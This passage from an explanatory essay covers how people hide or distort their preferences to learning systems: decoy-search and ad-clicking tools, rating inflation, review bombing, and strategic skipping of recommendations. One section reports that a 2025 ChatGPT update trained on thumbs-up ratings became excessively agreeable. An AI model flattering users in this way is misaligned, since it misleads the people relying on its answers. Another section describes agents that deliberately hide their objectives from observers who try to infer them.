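*The Ratchet Effect*, a study in *Management Science*, comes to a different conclusion for managers. Using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, it confirms that firms raise targets after a good year, which earlier researchers often took as a sign of the ratchet effect. The study argues that the test should be whether good performance makes the next target harder to reach. It finds the opposite, since managers who did well thought their next targets were easier.

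The two studies can both be right. In the survey data, the finding was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which is where the theory predicts the least reason to hold back. A firm that raises a target by less than it could lets a good manager keep part of the gain, much as a seller with a binding contract does. The survey is evidence against the assumption that when a learner raises its demands after good performance, it always discourages that performance. But the survey relies on managers' own judgments of how hard their targets are, and the confidence they gain from a good year may affect those judgments.

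Neither study is about shoppers. The theory suggests that shoppers' restraint would be hard to find in sales records, because in the two-period example it showed up only as a lower first price. The popularity of loyalty cards suggests that many shoppers either don't think ahead about prices or consider the discounts worth it. An experiment like the one Cen and colleagues ran with music could test whether shoppers hold back, by showing everyone the same prices and varying only whether people believe their purchases will affect later ones.

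### A recommender that means well

A buyer who refuses a bargain and a viewer who skips a good cat video both give up something now because of how a learner would use their true preferences. Both mislead a learner that assumes their choices show those preferences. In both cases, the learner can also gain by promising to ignore some of its data. Haupt and colleagues proposed such a promise for videos that everyone likes, and a seller that promises not to use purchase records raises its own profit.

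But the viewer wants the recommender to infer her preferences accurately, while the buyer doesn't want the seller to learn what he would pay. A recommender with perfect information about the viewer's preferences would give her what she wants, so she could stop steering. With the same information about the buyer, a seller would charge 10 every time, and the buyer would lose everything he gained by holding back.

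For the same reason, a deal isn't necessarily good just because buyers can safely be honest. The seller that commits to charging 10 twice meets the first condition in Cen and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness, because no buyer can gain by acting strategically. It fails the second for any κ above zero, because honest buyers gain nothing. The seller that doesn't commit gives buyers a reason to hold back but leaves them better off. Total value is also higher without the commitment, at 12 instead of 10, because low-value buyers get the good once instead of never.

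Many systems can use what they learn about people both to help them and to take advantage of them. An online shop can use the same purchase record to recommend products and to set prices, so a shopper who lingers over expensive headphones may get better suggestions, higher prices or both. In the earlier example of better service, high-value buyers who couldn't delete their cookies accepted tracking because refusing the first offer would not have left them better off. They could work this out because they knew how the seller would use the record. Shoppers who don't know this may hold back from a system that would only have helped them.

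## Decoys, noise and other ways to hide preferences

A shopper who doesn't want a shop to learn how much they would pay can buy less. People can also hide what they want by taking extra actions that make it unclear which ones reflect their preferences. Brunton and Nissenbaum (2011), in *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, call this obfuscation, which they define as producing misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse whoever is collecting it, or to make the true data slower and more expensive to pick out.

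Someone who obfuscates keeps using the service, unlike someone who abstains. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, but it can't hide a query from a search engine that has to read the query to answer it. Obfuscation also has a different aim from steering. The viewer who skipped the cat video wanted a better feed, while a person who obfuscates would be content if the system learned nothing.

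### Decoy searches

In 2006, AOL published the search queries of about 650,000 users, and people soon worked out who some of them were. That year Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a user's searches among fake ones. The first version took its decoys from a fixed word list, so any search that used other words had to be real. Later versions start with phrases from news feeds and gradually replace them with phrases from the results of the user's own searches, so the decoys come to resemble the user's own interests. TrackMeNot also sends related queries in quick bursts and sometimes clicks on a result, as a person would, but it avoids clicking on advertisements.

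Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search engine could filter out the decoys. They picked 60 people from the AOL records and replayed each person's third month of searches through a browser running TrackMeNot. They trained standard classification programs on each person's first two months of searches and on a week of decoys from a separate copy of the extension. On average, the programs recognized 49% of the real queries and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones.

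Suppose a user sends 100 real queries and 1,000 decoys. At those rates, the search engine would identify 49 queries as real and would almost certainly be right about all of them, which is enough to build a profile of the user. About 5% of the roughly 1,050 remaining queries would also be real, so the user could still plausibly claim that any one of them was a decoy.

Sending more decoys did not hide the real queries any better. Peddinti and Saxena varied the rate for one user from at most ten decoys an hour to ten a minute, and their most consistent program recognized 56% of the real queries at every rate. The program relied on the words in the queries, and more decoys only added more of the same kind of words.

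The average covers large differences between people, since the programs recognized all of some people's queries and less than a tenth of others'. It also uses the best result from several programs, and a real search engine wouldn't know in advance which would do best. The programs recognized none of a person's queries when the researchers trained them on someone else's searches. The main threat is therefore a search engine that already has many of the user's past searches to train on, as it would if the person installed TrackMeNot after years of searching.

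Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011), in *TrackMeNot*, reply that such a filter discards half of the user's real queries, and that the test never restarted the browser, so the extension could not refresh its phrases. Their redesigned version copies the timing and topics of the user's own searches. It also simulates typing, so that the search engine receives the requests for suggestions that typing normally triggers.

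They tested the new version on eight fresh Yahoo accounts, sending about 180 decoy searches from each on a few chosen topics. Yahoo showed users the interests it had inferred about them, and on average its lists included 44% of the categories under the chosen topics. But only 20% of the interests it listed belonged to those topics, partly because it mistook searches with country names for travel plans. The test shows that decoys can shape a profile, but not that they conceal a real person's interests, because the accounts contained no real searches.

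### How much doubt a false signal creates

Decoys protect people by making it plausible that they didn't mean what they did. Suppose 10% of people have a certain interest, and everyone sends a signal about it that is true with probability 3/4 and the opposite otherwise. An observer who sees someone signal the interest calculates the probability that they have it:

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.075 / 0.30 = 25%

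If everyone were honest, everyone who signaled the interest would have it. Here three out of four don't, so those who do can credibly deny it.

This protection weakens if people signal repeatedly and randomize each signal separately. Two signals of interest raise the probability to 50%, and three raise it to 75%. If each person instead drew once and always repeated the same signal, the probability would stay at 25%. Toubiana and colleagues apply a similar idea to a user who looks up sports results every week. They recommend that TrackMeNot search for at least one false interest just as regularly.

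The observer can still learn about the group. An observer who knows that a quarter of the signals are false and sees 30% of people signal the interest can work out that 10% have it. An observer who took the signals at face value would conclude that 30% do.

In this example everyone adds noise, but in practice few people use decoys. Toubiana and colleagues give a formula for the doubt about a single query when decoys look exactly like real queries:

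doubt = (probability that the user runs decoy software) × (share of queries that are decoys)

If one user in a thousand runs decoy software and half of their queries are decoys, an observer would put the chance that any given query is a decoy at only 0.05%. If the observer has to assume that anyone might be running the software, that estimate rises to 50%. The software would then protect even people who never installed it, because they could claim that they had. This works only if the software is popular and the observer can't tell who uses it. *Your Interests According to Google* (2016) notes that few people have adopted obfuscation tools.

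### Clicking on every advertisement

AdNauseam, another extension that Nissenbaum helped create, applies the idea to advertising. According to *Engineering Privacy and Protest* (Howe and Nissenbaum, 2017), it can hide the ads on a page, saves them in a gallery for the user, and visits their links in the background as though the user had clicked. Users can set the probability that it clicks on each ad. By default, it makes an exception for sites that promise not to track visitors.

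If AdNauseam hides every tracking advertisement, the user never clicks on one, so the decoy clicks have no real clicks to conceal. Howe and Nissenbaum have two other reasons for them. They regard privacy as a shared good, like clean air, and want the decoys to protect everyone by making tracking data less valuable, whereas an ordinary ad blocker protects only its own user. They also want to give users a way to protest.

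Protesting against tracking and polluting the tracker's data are conflicting aims, because a protest has to be noticed and polluted data has to pass as genuine. A tracker can easily spot a user who clicks on everything and discard that user's data, which protects the user but leaves the rest of the data clean. Clicking on fewer things is probably harder to detect, but it makes a weaker protest.

The extension can also fail unnoticed. To protect users from malicious software, it doesn't run the code that advertising servers send back, and some servers count a click only after that code runs. Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling* reports later tests in which Google did not filter out most of AdNauseam's clicks. Nissenbaum herself was one of the testers, according to InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy*. Google accepting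 a click doesn't show that the click changed anyone's profile.

In *HARPO*, Zhang, Psounis and colleagues (2021) measured changes in profiles directly. Their tool of the same name adds fake page visits to a user's browsing, using reinforcement learning to choose the pages that distort the profile most. They compared it with adapted versions of AdNauseam and of Mozilla's TrackThis, which opens a set list of pages, and with a method that picked page categories at random. In each case, one visit in ten was fake. The table shows the share of the interests assigned by the data broker Oracle that the fake visits had introduced.

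| Tool | Simulated browsing | Browsing by real AOL users |
|---|---|---|
| AdNauseam (adapted) | 13% | 6% |
| TrackThis (adapted) | 33% | 13% |
| Random categories | 33% | 24% |
| HARPO | 43% | 45% |

The AdNauseam figures only approximate the real extension's results, since the adapted version visited random pages from a collection of advertisements instead of clicking on the ads the user came across.

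Even HARPO mostly added false interests instead of removing true ones. In the simulated histories, it added an average of 3.9 and removed 1.3, which suggests that about four fifths of the true interests stayed in the profile. An advertiser would waste money on such a profile, but a person's sensitive interest would probably still be in it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a program to detect which browsing histories contained fake visits. It detected AdNauseam and TrackThis most easily, perhaps because a history full of advertising pages stands out. For every tool, more fake visits generally gave more protection but made detection easier.

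A company that learns from people's data may also control the tools they use to hide their preferences from it. In January 2017, Google banned AdNauseam from its Chrome store, which had supplied most of the 50,000 or more copies distributed in the previous six months. Google cited a rule that an extension must have a single clear purpose. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that AdNauseam's purpose is clear, and that Google's business depends on the tracking that AdNauseam resists.

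### Separate accounts, private windows and avoided searches

People can also hide their preferences without special software. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight* describes shoppers who share discount cards, so the store can't tell who bought what.

With separate accounts and private browsing, all the data stay true, but no single record contains everything. A private window starts without the cookies that link a person's visits, and a second account can hold an interest that the person keeps out of the first. Participants in the music experiment by Cen and colleagues described both habits.

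An observer may be able to join the pieces again. Toubiana and colleagues cite an experiment with Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, in which 46% of the users observed were connected to a Google account. People's searches can also identify them. *On the effectiveness of anonymizing networks for web search privacy* tested whether a search engine that knew a person's earlier searches could find that person's new ones among other people's anonymous searches. On average, the search engine correctly identified 26% of the new searches when they were mixed with those of 99 other people, and 19% when they were mixed with those of 999 others.

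Avoided searches are hard to count because they leave no record. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman cite a figure of 85% for adult internet users who have taken steps to avoid surveillance. That figure includes hiding from other people as well as from companies, and it doesn't show how many use private windows or skip a search. The private-mode question in the TikTok survey is a closer measure. A tenth of respondents said they were avoiding content they didn't want to be associated with.

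Avoiding all tracking can itself attract attention. *Your Interests According to Google* notes that people who block profiling can be identified by their lack of a profile.

### What choices reveal when people mind being understood

Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, ask what an observer can conclude from people's choices when those people care what the observer infers. Their example is Alice, who likes political blog a best but reads b because she doesn't want to reveal her views. In the model, Alice picks one item from each menu and expects the observer to conclude that she prefers it to everything else on that menu. She cares about both the item and the comparisons the observer infers.

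The researchers assume that Alice always prefers to reveal less and that she has a fixed private ranking of the items, which would decide her choice if every option revealed the same thing. They prove that even under these assumptions, any set of choices is compatible with any private ranking. The observer therefore can't rule out any ranking, even if he designs the menus himself.

Choosing any option from a menu reveals the same number of comparisons. If Alice picks a from a, b and c, she reveals that she prefers a to b and to c. If she picks b, she reveals that she prefers b to a and to c. Neither set of comparisons contains the other, so assuming that she prefers to reveal less doesn't determine which set she would rather reveal. Whatever she picks, she could have picked it to avoid revealing a particular preference.

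An observer can learn something if he assumes more about her concerns. Cummings and colleagues propose a model in which each revealed comparison carries its own penalty:

value of picking x = u(x) − the sum of v(x, y) over every other item y on the menu

Here u(x) is how much Alice likes x, and v(x, y) is how much she minds revealing that she prefers x to y. Suppose she picks a when the menu is a and b, but switches to b when c is added. Standard choice theory doesn't allow this, since c gives her no reason to like a less. In the additive model, the switch means she minds revealing that she prefers a to c more than revealing that she prefers b to c. Suppose adding d instead of c also makes her switch to b. The model then implies that she won't pick a when all four items are on the menu, so if she does, the observer can reject the model.

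The impossibility result is more a warning about theory than a description of real shoppers, because it allows for every conceivable concern. In the false-signals example, the observer learned the group's true interests because he knew how often people misled him. A company that knows roughly which subjects embarrass people can similarly narrow down what their choices mean.

The result gives companies a reason not to disclose what they record. Cummings and colleagues point out that an observer can learn a lot from people who don't know they are being watched, and much less from those who do.

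### How little an agent has to give up

Alice can hide her preferences, but she has to read a blog she likes less. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies how to hide an objective from a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning. In its example, a radar deliberately responds less well than it could, so that an adversary trying to infer its strategy reconstructs it poorly.

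Such a sacrifice can be small. Suppose a radar divides 10 units of power between two targets, and its payoff is

0.7 × ln(power on target 1) + 0.3 × ln(power on target 2)

The best split is 7 and 3, so an observer who assumes the radar acts optimally can read the weights directly from its behavior.

| Split | Weights the observer infers | Cost, as a share of the radar's power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 |
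| 6 and 4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | about 2% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | about 8% |

Near the best split of power between two targets, shifting a little power gains almost as much on one target as it loses on the other. The radar can therefore hide a little about its priorities with very little loss, and completely hiding which target matters more reduces its performance by about 8%.

The researchers' more general method uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which gives a set of inequalities that an agent's choices satisfy only if the agent could be maximizing some utility. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes how a radar can adjust its responses until they barely satisfy these inequalities, making it hard for the observer to tell that the radar is maximizing anything.

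The agent has to know how the observer draws its inferences. In the example, an observer who knew that the radar always moved one unit could correct for the move. A radar can calculate such adjustments, but a person choosing videos would need software to do it.

Preferences also get harder to hide as the observer sees more behavior. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) studies an agent that must hide which of several known rewards it is pursuing during a single run. But inverse reinforcement learning typically uses many runs, and recommenders and search engines usually see people's choices day after day.

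### Who pays for the noise

A person who fills a profile with false interests will get less relevant suggestions, and the decoys may be embarrassing. Peddinti and Saxena mention the worry that TrackMeNot could search for terms like "HIV" or "bombings" on a user's behalf, and its developers reply that users can choose the news feeds it draws on. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of HARPO to avoid changing chosen interests. It changed an average of 0.12 protected interests per profile, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary version.

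Decoys also cost advertisers money. In the simulated histories, HARPO raised the average bid for showing a user an advertisement from $0.29 to $1.82 per thousand views, though the user's real interests hadn't changed. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is still better for the industry than ad blocking, which eliminates the revenue. They also designed HARPO not to click on advertisements, to avoid what they call "overt ad fraud." Howe and Nissenbaum reject that charge against AdNauseam, because people who commit click fraud do it for money and AdNauseam's users earn nothing. This answers the accusation of fraud well, but a small business still pays as much for a decoy click as for a fraudulent one.

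False data harms other users when a system relies on everyone's data to serve each person. In the example with false signals, a recommender that took the signals at face value would estimate that an interest was three times as common as it is and give it too much space. Howe and Nissenbaum want to spoil the data in this way because they think trackers shouldn't have it. The same noise would do more harm in a book recommender that readers with unusual tastes depend on.

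Noise also affects people whose real behavior resembles the decoys. A filter for fake searches that also discards half of someone's real ones will serve that person badly, even if they never used decoys. If an observer acts on every signal of a sensitive interest, three quarters of the people it singles out in the example will not have that interest. Toubiana and colleagues expect a cautious observer to hold back for fear of accusing the wrong person, but a careless one might act anyway.

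Defenders of obfuscation reply that people often can't refuse to be observed. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum describe an ordinary city dweller who is on camera from the moment she leaves her apartment. Her bank and the shops she passes also film her, and she can hardly live in the city without using them. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of their book on obfuscation, agrees that obfuscation can help the weak but calls it at most "a second-best kind of privacy," worse than rules and design that make it safe to share data.

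Brunton and Nissenbaum say the makers of such tools should ask whether their aims are worthy and whether they could achieve them while burdening others less. TrackMeNot is harder to defend on the second question than AdNauseam. As Howe and Nissenbaum acknowledge, people who dislike being tracked by a search engine can switch to one that doesn't track them, such as DuckDuckGo, but they may have to give up the web to escape advertising trackers.

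## Inflated and exaggerated ratings

Unlike decoy searches, ratings are supposed to state openly what people want, but a false rating is easy to give. A viewer who skips a good cat video misses the video, while a client who gives five stars to a job worth three loses almost nothing. Even a small reason to misstate an opinion can therefore change a rating, and people who rate workers, films and chatbots have several such reasons.

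### How much a five-star rating reveals

Suppose half the sellers on a site are good and always get five stars. If bad sellers get five stars 20% of the time, a buyer who sees one five-star rating can work out the chance that the seller is good:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

If buyers become more generous and give bad sellers five stars 90% of the time, the chance falls to 53%, barely better than a coin toss.

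More ratings can make up for this, but slowly. Two five-star ratings raise the chance to 96% in the first case, but in the second it takes 31 in a row to reach the same level, and a new seller won't have that many.

A lower rating, by contrast, proves that the seller is bad in both cases, so buyers have good reason to react strongly to it. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) cites research on eBay showing that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative feedback.

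### Nine years of ratings in a labor market

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online labor market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer can rate the worker from 1 to 5 on six aspects of the job. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and almost half of that rise came in 2007. The share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose on four other marketplaces, including a home-sharing site and a rival labor market.

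Higher ratings could simply mean better work, so Filippas and colleagues compared the public ratings with other measures of the same employers' satisfaction.

One measure compared private feedback with public ratings. In April 2013 the platform began asking employers whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not," while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not," 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost nobody gave good private feedback and a low public rating. The platform switched to a private score from 0 to 10 in June 2014, and over the following months the private average fell while the public average for the same contracts rose slightly. If the work had been improving, both averages should have risen.

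The written comments cover the platform's whole history. The researchers trained a program to predict star ratings from the words, using only comments from the earliest quarter, then ran it on later comments. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the program predicted only 4.25 for the later comments. By this measure, about two thirds of the rise was inflation. When the researchers used a program trained on a later period, the share was 57%.

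In a simpler check that compared identical sentences from 2008 and 2015, inflation accounted for 52% of the rise in ratings between those years. In the 2020 version of the paper, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

Filippas and colleagues regard these shares as lower bounds because comments can inflate too. One employer praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development." But the method can also overstate inflation, because people write "good job" about anything from adequate to excellent work. If work improved, more of the people who wrote it in 2015 were describing excellent work, and their higher ratings were honest. Better work can't easily explain the extra star for "terrible" work, or why private and public scores moved apart. The evidence for inflation is therefore strong, but its exact share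 is less certain.

### Retaliation, kindness and thresholds

An employer may overrate a bad worker for fear of how the worker will react. Workers on this platform can't retaliate with a bad rating, because the platform reveals both sides' ratings at the same time, but they can complain, criticize the employer elsewhere or refuse further work. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave better public feedback. Employers may also be reluctant to hurt someone's chances of finding work.

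A change in March 2015 helps separate these motives. The platform began to show each worker's average private score on their profile, and updated it only after five new scores so that workers couldn't tell who gave which score. Employers who feared only retaliation had little reason to change their scores, while those who didn't want to harm workers now had a reason to raise them.

The private scores began to rise immediately, although the tone of the comments barely changed. On the ten-point scale, the gap between the actual scores and those predicted from comments widened by about 0.13 points on average. This effect was small, but the gap kept growing by about 0.01 points a month. Filippas and colleagues calculate that the average score would reach the top of the scale in about seven years at that rate. They interpret the rise in scores as evidence that employers care about workers' prospects.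 Workers may also have pressed harder for good scores once the scores mattered.

Kindness alone would make ratings high, but it wouldn't make them keep rising. Filippas and colleagues suggest that as five stars becomes normal, a lower rating does more damage, so raters become even less willing to give one. Their formal model doesn't quite produce this spiral. It has only good and bad ratings, and an employer reports bad work honestly if

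b > c × Δw

Here b is the employer's benefit from telling the truth, Δw is the pay the worker loses because of a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels. Suppose half the workers succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20%. If every employer is honest, a bad rating costs a worker 0.36 of the value of a successful job. If employers almost never report bad work, it costs only about 0.18, because a good rating is then weak evidence of a worker's ability. The penalty in the model therefore shrinks as ratings inflate. The spiral is more plausible on a scale with middle grades, where four stars can change from praise to a warning.

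A platform's own rules can push ratings up. Garg and Johari report that an Uber driver with an average of 4.6 is at risk of deactivation, which means losing access to the app. A driver who gets four stars from every passenger is well below that level, and nine five-star ratings and a single one-star rating average exactly 4.6. A passenger who thinks the ride was fine but nothing special must either overpraise the driver or endanger the driver's job. Filippas and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017 got five stars.

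### Low ratings that aim at the average

Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate films or products, because a film can't complain about a low rating and few viewers worry about harming it. But a viewer may still exaggerate to move the average. Suppose nine people have given a film 4.5 stars on average, and a tenth thinks it deserves 4. An honest rating would bring the average to 4.45. A one-star rating would bring it to 4.15, which is closer to 4. The newsletter colleague reasoned the same way when she showed the assistant a draft more formal than she wanted.

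According to research that Garg and Johari cite, Amazon ratings tend to have a large peak near the top of the scale and a smaller one near the bottom. This pattern would appear if people exaggerated their ratings, but also if people with mild opinions didn't bother to rate.

One exaggerated rating barely changes the average once hundreds of people have rated an item, but an organized group can change it a lot. In review bombing, many people give low ratings at about the same time, often to protest something other than the item's quality, such as a price increase or an author's politics. Suppose a book has 200 ratings that average 4.2, and 100 protesters each give it one star. The average drops to 3.1. If later readers like the book as much as the early ones did, it takes 1,300 more ratings to bring the average back to 4.0.

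Review bombers may be real readers with a sincere complaint, so a site that removes their ratings has to decide which complaints count. Limiting who can rate avoids some of these decisions. In the labor market, only employers who have completed a contract can rate the worker, larger contracts count for more, and profiles display ratings from the last six months most prominently. A campaign there would be expensive, and its effect would fade. A book site could require proof of purchase, but that would exclude people who borrowed the book.

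### Rating films to get better recommendations

People also rate things to train the system that serves them. Harper, Li and colleagues (2005), in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*, modeled how many films people rate on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In a simplified form of their model, a user who has rated x films gets

benefit = γ · x^β + f · x + h − c · x

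The first term is the value of the recommendations, which improve with each rating but by less and less. γ is how much the user cares about them, and β is between 0 and 1 and higher for people with unusual tastes. Rating a film brings f in fun and costs c in effort, and h is the enjoyment of everything else on the site. If rating is more effort than fun, the user does best to stop at

x = (βγ / (c − f))^(1 / (1 − β))

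With β = 0.5, γ = 2 and a net effort of 0.05 per film, a user stops after rating 400 films. If a better interface lowers the net effort to 0.04, the user stops after 625. Someone who finds rating more fun than effort has no reason to stop.

Harper and colleagues surveyed 357 MovieLens users in June and July 2004 and compared their answers with their activity on the site. Recommendations were among the top three reasons for using MovieLens for 92% of them. Finding rating fun and having unusual tastes significantly predicted how many films a user rated, but benefiting more from recommendations did not. People also rated films to keep a list of what they had seen and to influence others.

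This finding is weak evidence that people don't rate for the sake of recommendations. Many users resisted putting a price on a free service, so the researchers had to estimate the benefit indirectly, and their estimates correlated only weakly (0.23) with what users reported. The users were also enthusiasts, half of whom had rated more than 550 films.

The model explains how many ratings people give, but not whether the ratings are honest. A user could overrate a film to get more like it, much as some listeners in the music experiment used the like button. The survey's other motives affect honesty in different ways. People who use their ratings as a film diary would spoil it by exaggerating, but people who rate to influence others have a reason to exaggerate, like the viewer who wanted to lower a film's average.

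### Thumbs up and thumbs down for chat assistants

Chat assistants often have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below their answers. An assistant doesn't lose work over a bad rating, so the pressures that inflated ratings in the labor market should be weak here. But the ratings can still mislead a developer who uses them to judge or train the assistant.

Ratings depend on who bothers to press a button. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 4% of the time. Half of all ratings are then negative. If dissatisfied users tire of complaining and press the button only 1% of the time, the positive share rises from 50% to 80%, although the answers are no better.

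The buttons also measure whether people liked an answer, not whether it was right. Someone who asks an assistant to check a mistaken argument may reward it for agreeing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. Users who sincerely preferred flattery could mislead the system without being strategic.

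A user who wants shorter answers might strategically give a thumbs-down to a correct but long one, which a developer could mistake for an error report. How common this is probably depends on how much people know about the training, as the ultimatum-game experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest.

When few people give feedback, each person's ratings carry more weight. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, for example, a single user changed a shared model for everyone.

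### Changing when people see ratings and how they give them

Hiding reviews until both sides have submitted theirs removes one way to retaliate. Before 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so the second reviewer could reward or punish the first for their review, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports a large experiment in which Airbnb, for one group, hid each review until both the guest and the host had submitted a review or two weeks had passed since checkout.

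Under the new rule, people retaliated and returned favors less, and ratings fell. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other person had written. But the drop in ratings was small. For the share of five-star ratings, Filippas and colleagues report a drop of 1.5 percentage points in one version of their paper and 1.2% in another. Fradkin reports in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the researchers detected no effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. This fits the evidence from the labor market, where ratings inflated even though the platform already revealed both sides' ratings at the same time.

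Changing the words on the scale had a much larger effect. Garg and Johari analyzed a 90-day test run in 2018 on the same labor market that Filippas and colleagues studied. After each job, the platform asked clients one extra private question about the freelancer and randomly assigned them to different versions of it. On a plain scale from 0 to 5, 80.6% of the ratings were 5. Other clients chose from phrases such as "Above Average" and "Best Freelancer I've Hired," and at most 35.8% of the ratings on any of these verbal scales were the top choice.

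Garg and Johari suggest that people dislike feeling dishonest. Five stars has come to mean "acceptable," so people can give it to mediocre work without feeling that they are lying, but they would feel dishonest calling a mediocre freelancer the best they had ever hired.

The new ratings were also more informative. Clients who called a freelancer the best they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire that person during the test, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a 5 on the plain scale. The average verbal ratings did not visibly rise over the 90 days, although clients who rated many freelancers became more generous, by perhaps a full point over 100 ratings. When the site introduced a numerical scale in 2007, the average rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in three months.

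One version of the question told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the version without that statement, so the wording of the scale seems to have mattered much more than concern for the freelancer. But clients saw the question alongside other private ones and may not have expected their answers to harm the freelancer anyway. The test can't show whether "Best Freelancer I've Hired" would stay rare if it appeared on a public profile. The site's private scores began to inflate once they became public.

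Employers are more candid when their scores have no consequences, but platforms collect scores in order to use them. Even if a platform kept scores private and used them only to decide which workers to recommend, employers who found out would again have a reason to rate generously, though probably a weaker one than when scores appeared on workers' profiles.

Paying for more reviews doesn't solve this. In another Airbnb study that Fradkin describes, reviews people wrote for an incentive were more negative than other reviews but reflected quality less accurately. A lower average rating therefore doesn't prove that ratings have become more honest.

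A platform can also give more weight to raters whose scores match other evidence. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) identifies groups of reviewers who tend to give low ratings and examines how well their ratings predict a restaurant's quality. But strictness is an imperfect guide, because a reviewer who gives every restaurant two stars is as uninformative as one who gives every restaurant five.

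People's actions after giving a rating are often better evidence than the rating itself, so Garg and Johari used rehiring to test their scales. A client may give a bad freelancer five stars out of kindness but is unlikely to pay for more bad work. Rehiring is still a noisy measure, since the freelancer may refuse or the client may have no further jobs. It is also useful only because faking it costs money. A film site that gave more weight to people who watched to the end would be easier to mislead, because anyone can leave a film running without watching it.

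## How a learner should read behavior that may be strategic

Rehiring a freelancer is good evidence of satisfaction because it costs money, but most learners have only signals that take little effort to give, such as clicks, skips and ratings. A learner can sometimes remove people's reason to distort these signals, as a platform does when it is trustworthy in Cen and colleagues' sense, or make people lose something by distorting them, as in a collegial game. Otherwise it has to allow for the possibility that people are steering it.

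### Modeling the strategy

A learner that assumes myopic behavior uses the probability that someone with certain tastes would skip a video. It could instead use the probability that they would skip it given what they expect the learner to infer from the skip.

Suppose half of users like cat videos. Those who like them skip 10% of them, and everyone else skips 90%. If everyone is myopic, the chance that someone who skips a cat video likes cat videos is

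(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

Now suppose 40% of users are strategic, and that strategic users who like cat videos skip 80% of them to keep them from taking over the feed. People who like cat videos then skip 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38% of them on average, and the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 30%

More evidence doesn't quickly bring the two learners' estimates together. After five skips in a row, the learner that assumes myopic behavior is practically certain that the person dislikes cat videos, while the learner that allows for strategy still gives an 18% chance that the person likes them.

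Strategic users can do little to defeat this correction. Even if they skipped 90% of cat videos, the same share as people who dislike them, the chance after one skip would rise only to 32%.

However, the corrected estimate isn't enough to decide what to recommend. The viewer in the earlier example enjoyed one cat video but valued a feed full of them at only 0.3 per video. A learner that correctly inferred she likes cat videos and filled her feed with them would give her the feed she was trying to avoid. It needs to model how much of something people want as well as whether they like it.

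The learner also has to know how many users are strategic, which it can't tell from skips alone. In the example with strategic users, people skip 64% of all cat videos. They would also skip 64% if nobody were strategic and only 32.5% of users liked cat videos, but then someone who skipped a cat video would have just a 5% chance of liking them. With longer histories, the learner could find a group of users who skip 80% of the time, but it couldn't tell whether they like cat videos.

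The learner could test for strategic behavior by announcing that skips would not count for a week. If nobody were strategic, people would still skip 64% of cat videos, but if 40% of them were, the figure would fall to 50%. The drop might be smaller in practice, because some people may keep steering out of habit, as participants in the ultimatum-game experiments seemed to.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. In their model, a leader commits to a way of acting, and a follower with unknown preferences responds with some randomness. For example, the leader might be rangers choosing where to patrol, and the follower a poacher choosing where to hunt. They show that in some games, a leader that always acts the same way can't learn enough to choose well, however long it watches.

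Suppose the rangers patrol the north of a park half the time, and a poacher usually hunts there. One kind of poacher gains 4 in the north when it is unguarded and nothing when it is guarded. Another kind gains 2 there either way. Both kinds would gain 1 in the south. Both expect to gain 2 in the north, so they behave identically. If the rangers start guarding the north all the time, the first kind will mostly move south and the second will mostly stay.

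The algorithm that Bergerault and colleagues propose varies the leader's behavior to get the most informative responses. The leader's remaining loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. They also show that no method can improve much on that rate. But the follower in their model responds only to what the leader is doing now. A poacher who knew that the rangers were experimenting could mislead them, as the buyer with a value of 10 misled pricing software by refusing low prices.

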